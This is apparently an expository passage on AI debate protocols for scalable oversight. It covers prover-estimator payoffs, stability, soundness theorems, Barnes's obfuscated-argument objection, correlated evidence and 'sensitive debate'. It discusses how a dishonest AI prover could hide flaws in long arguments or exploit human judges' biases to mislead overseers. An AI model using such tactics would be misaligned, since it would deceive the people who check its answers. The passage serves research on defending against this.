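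The prover also receives $1/\rho^{d+1}$ at the start if a random draw using the estimator's first probability matches its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose that in the last round the estimator gives 90% to a subclaim, and the prover can see that it has a 99% chance of being true. The prover calls the estimate too low and gains 0.99 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.09 on average, which is the size of the error. If the estimator had said 99%, the prover would have gained nothing on average by calling the estimate too low or too high.

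Unlike the Brier score, this payoff needs an opponent to reward honesty. If the prover always said "too low", the estimator would do best to report 100% every time. But the prover sees the estimate before choosing a direction and can profit from an error either way, so the estimator has to be accurate.

A prover that defends the flawed 100-step argument without being able to locate the flaw earns nothing on average. Suppose there is one split, and the estimator gives the conclusion 0% and each step 99%. The starting payment is zero, and the first-round payoff is also zero because every combination the estimator allows contains a false step. The prover then picks a step and claims that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if the step is false, so its gains and losses cancel on average over 100 tries. A prover that can locate the flaw can gain 0.99 by picking the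 false step and claiming that 99% is too high, which exposes the flaw. Alternatively, it can gain a certain 0.01 by picking any other step and claiming that 99% is too low.

### Stability

An honest prover has the opposite problem. Suppose all 100 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same figures as before. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so the prover can't win much by challenging a step.

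The theorem therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers with random errors, and $M$ the rule that combines them. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each answer in $z'$ is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr\bigl[M(z') \neq M(z)\bigr] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

This must hold however the errors depend on one another.

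An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has $\rho = 100$, because errors of 1% per step can be arranged so that one step is always false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug support it. If 60 of 90 studies do, the majority is lost only when at least 15 of those 60 are wrong. For that to happen every time, each of the 60 must be wrong a quarter of the time, even if the errors fall in the most damaging way, so $\rho = 4$.

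Suppose the rules set $\rho$ to 4 and allow one split. An honest estimator then pays an honest prover 1/4², or 0.0625. A dishonest one gives the true conclusion 0% and spreads its errors as thinly as possible:

| True claim | Smallest error on the subclaims | What lying costs the estimator | What honesty costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 90 studies support the drug (60 do) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
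| All 100 steps hold | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |

The penalty for lying is large in the first case and small in the second. Setting $\rho$ to 100 would fix the second case, but the prover would then earn only 0.0001 for honesty, which could easily be too little to affect training.

The school's paint bill also depends on all of its parts. With four subanswers, $\rho$ is 4. With 16 leaves on two levels, $\rho$ is 4 at each split and 16 overall. The protocol can handle such a tree, but doing so takes no less work than checking every leaf.

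### What the theorems cover

Let $V$ be the prover's total payoff. The main theorem has two halves:

$$\text{honest prover, stable argument:}\quad \mathbb{E}[V]\ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

$$\text{any prover:}\quad \mathbb{E}[V]\le \frac{\Pr(\text{prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

The first half, completeness, means that an honest prover can succeed on nearly all questions, provided that it can answer every subclaim it raises and has a stable argument. This result depends only on incentives. It holds against any estimator, however badly calibrated, because lying about probabilities lowers the estimator's payoff.

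The second half, soundness, means that a prover doesn't benefit from dishonesty. It doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing an unstable split. The small amount $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a particular false answer may still earn a good payoff.

Calibration enters in the proof of soundness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't tell apart from the truth. For every test $f$ in a class built from the prover's own abilities,

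$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x,z^{*},h(x))]-\mathbb{E}[f(x,z,h(x))]\,\bigr|<\delta$$

where $h(x)$ is the estimator's set of probabilities for input $x$, $z^{*}$ is the true set of answers, and $z$ is a set drawn from $h(x)$. One possible test counts the subclaims that the estimator rates at about 80% and that turn out to be true. To pass it, the estimator must be calibrated at 80% in the ordinary sense. Other tests look only at subclaims that the prover finds suspicious, so the estimator must also discriminate as well as the prover can. It may say 99% for every step only if the prover can't locate the flaw either.

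This proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure can't be run. The estimator's size also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. This factor is 4,096 for the four parts of the paint bill, about a billion for ten parts and about $2\times10^{90}$ for 100, so a long argument has to be broken down in many small splits.

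Another theorem covers the outcome of training when the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. The prover's answers are right with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ if the conditions on its arguments fail on at most a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. For 95% accuracy with one split and $\rho=4$, they can fail on at most about one question in 1,600.

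For practical use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking the estimates from token probabilities or repeated samples. Both methods often fail to identify a model's mistakes, and the theorems don't guarantee that a real model's estimates will meet the condition.

### Barnes's objection

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Barnes replied in the comments that the technical work impressed her, but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated easily stops dishonest ones, but it also rejects honest arguments of the same form. In her reading, stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends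 on every step.

Barnes saw hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things that debaters know have a short, stable justification. Barnes also saw hope in a better protocol, which might detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. It could then accept long, delicate arguments from debaters who understand them.

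Irving agreed with her and said that he and his colleagues hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments, since most experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted such experiments to aim for correct answers with very high reliability, not just a statistically significant gain over a baseline. The 2026 paper also acknowledges the limitation that the protocol rejects true claims whose only workable arguments are unstable, and suggests using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

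I think Barnes is right about what has been shown.

 The theorems remove the dishonest prover's advantage, but they leave the sound 100-step argument about as hard to accept as it was in 2020.

Other commenters questioned the assumptions behind soundness. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two must be similar models, because a much stronger prover could find arguments the estimator can't defend against. Charlie Steiner pointed out that human judges may have consistent biases, which a prover could exploit by steering toward claims people misjudge. Irving replied that such biases can make the whole tree unsafe before the choice of protocol matters, though some protocols may resist some of them.

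### Correlated evidence

The 2025 version included a way to secure stability by supporting each subclaim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent. Its author says that nobody who works on debate has checked the argument, and that the 2025 paper had already named the problem.

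Suppose 11 sources are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about six times in a million. If all 11 rely on the same faulty assumption, they are all wrong together, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, however many sources the prover adds. A judge who checks any one source still finds an error rate of 5% and sees nothing unusual.

A bare majority of sources failing together is worse than this shared blind spot, which the post treats as the worst case. If six randomly chosen sources fail at once, each source can be wrong only 5% of the time while the vote is wrong 9.2% of the time.

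The argument holds against the 2025 construction, which the 2026 revision dropped. The revised definition of stability already allows for errors that depend on one another in any way. For eleven unanimous sources, $\rho = 11/6$, and 11/6 × 5% gives the same 9.2%. But without the old construction, a prover has no general method for making an argument stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which questions have stable arguments.

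### A trial with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models as prover and estimator to debate answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both roles started from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator trained on its Brier score in every iteration, and the prover trained on its rewards in every fifth iteration.

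Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar trouble. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave each a probability of about 50% even though it had the passage.

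Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't establish that, since the models were small, the debates shallow and the judges' verdicts noisy. It also didn't test hidden flaws. The estimator was trained directly on the Brier score, so the trial gives little evidence about whether the protocol's own payoffs would produce calibrated estimates.

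Ordinary debate has had better results with stronger models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that ordinary debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, once the judge was capable enough. Those results don't show whether a strong model could fill the estimator's role.

### The same guarantee without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that drops the estimates. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. The opponent checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these marks, and the prover loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds a limit $\rho$. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues from there until human judgment settles the final subclaim.

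The opponent needs to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't need to know which subclaims are doubtful. If the prover falsely claims that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug, at least 15 of those 60 marks must be wrong, so an opponent who picks one at random finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. Eleven debates are enough to catch the prover with 95% probability. For the 100-step argument, the chance per debate is 1%, so reaching 95% takes 299 debates, which is more work than checking every step.

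With $d$ splits, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. This bound holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, so the theory for these arguments no longer depends on anyone's calibration.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Any such protocol needs a number of checks proportional to the number of steps in the argument, which is 100 in this example. They leave open whether a protocol could make more use of the opponent's ability to solve the subproblems, which is close to what Barnes hoped for.
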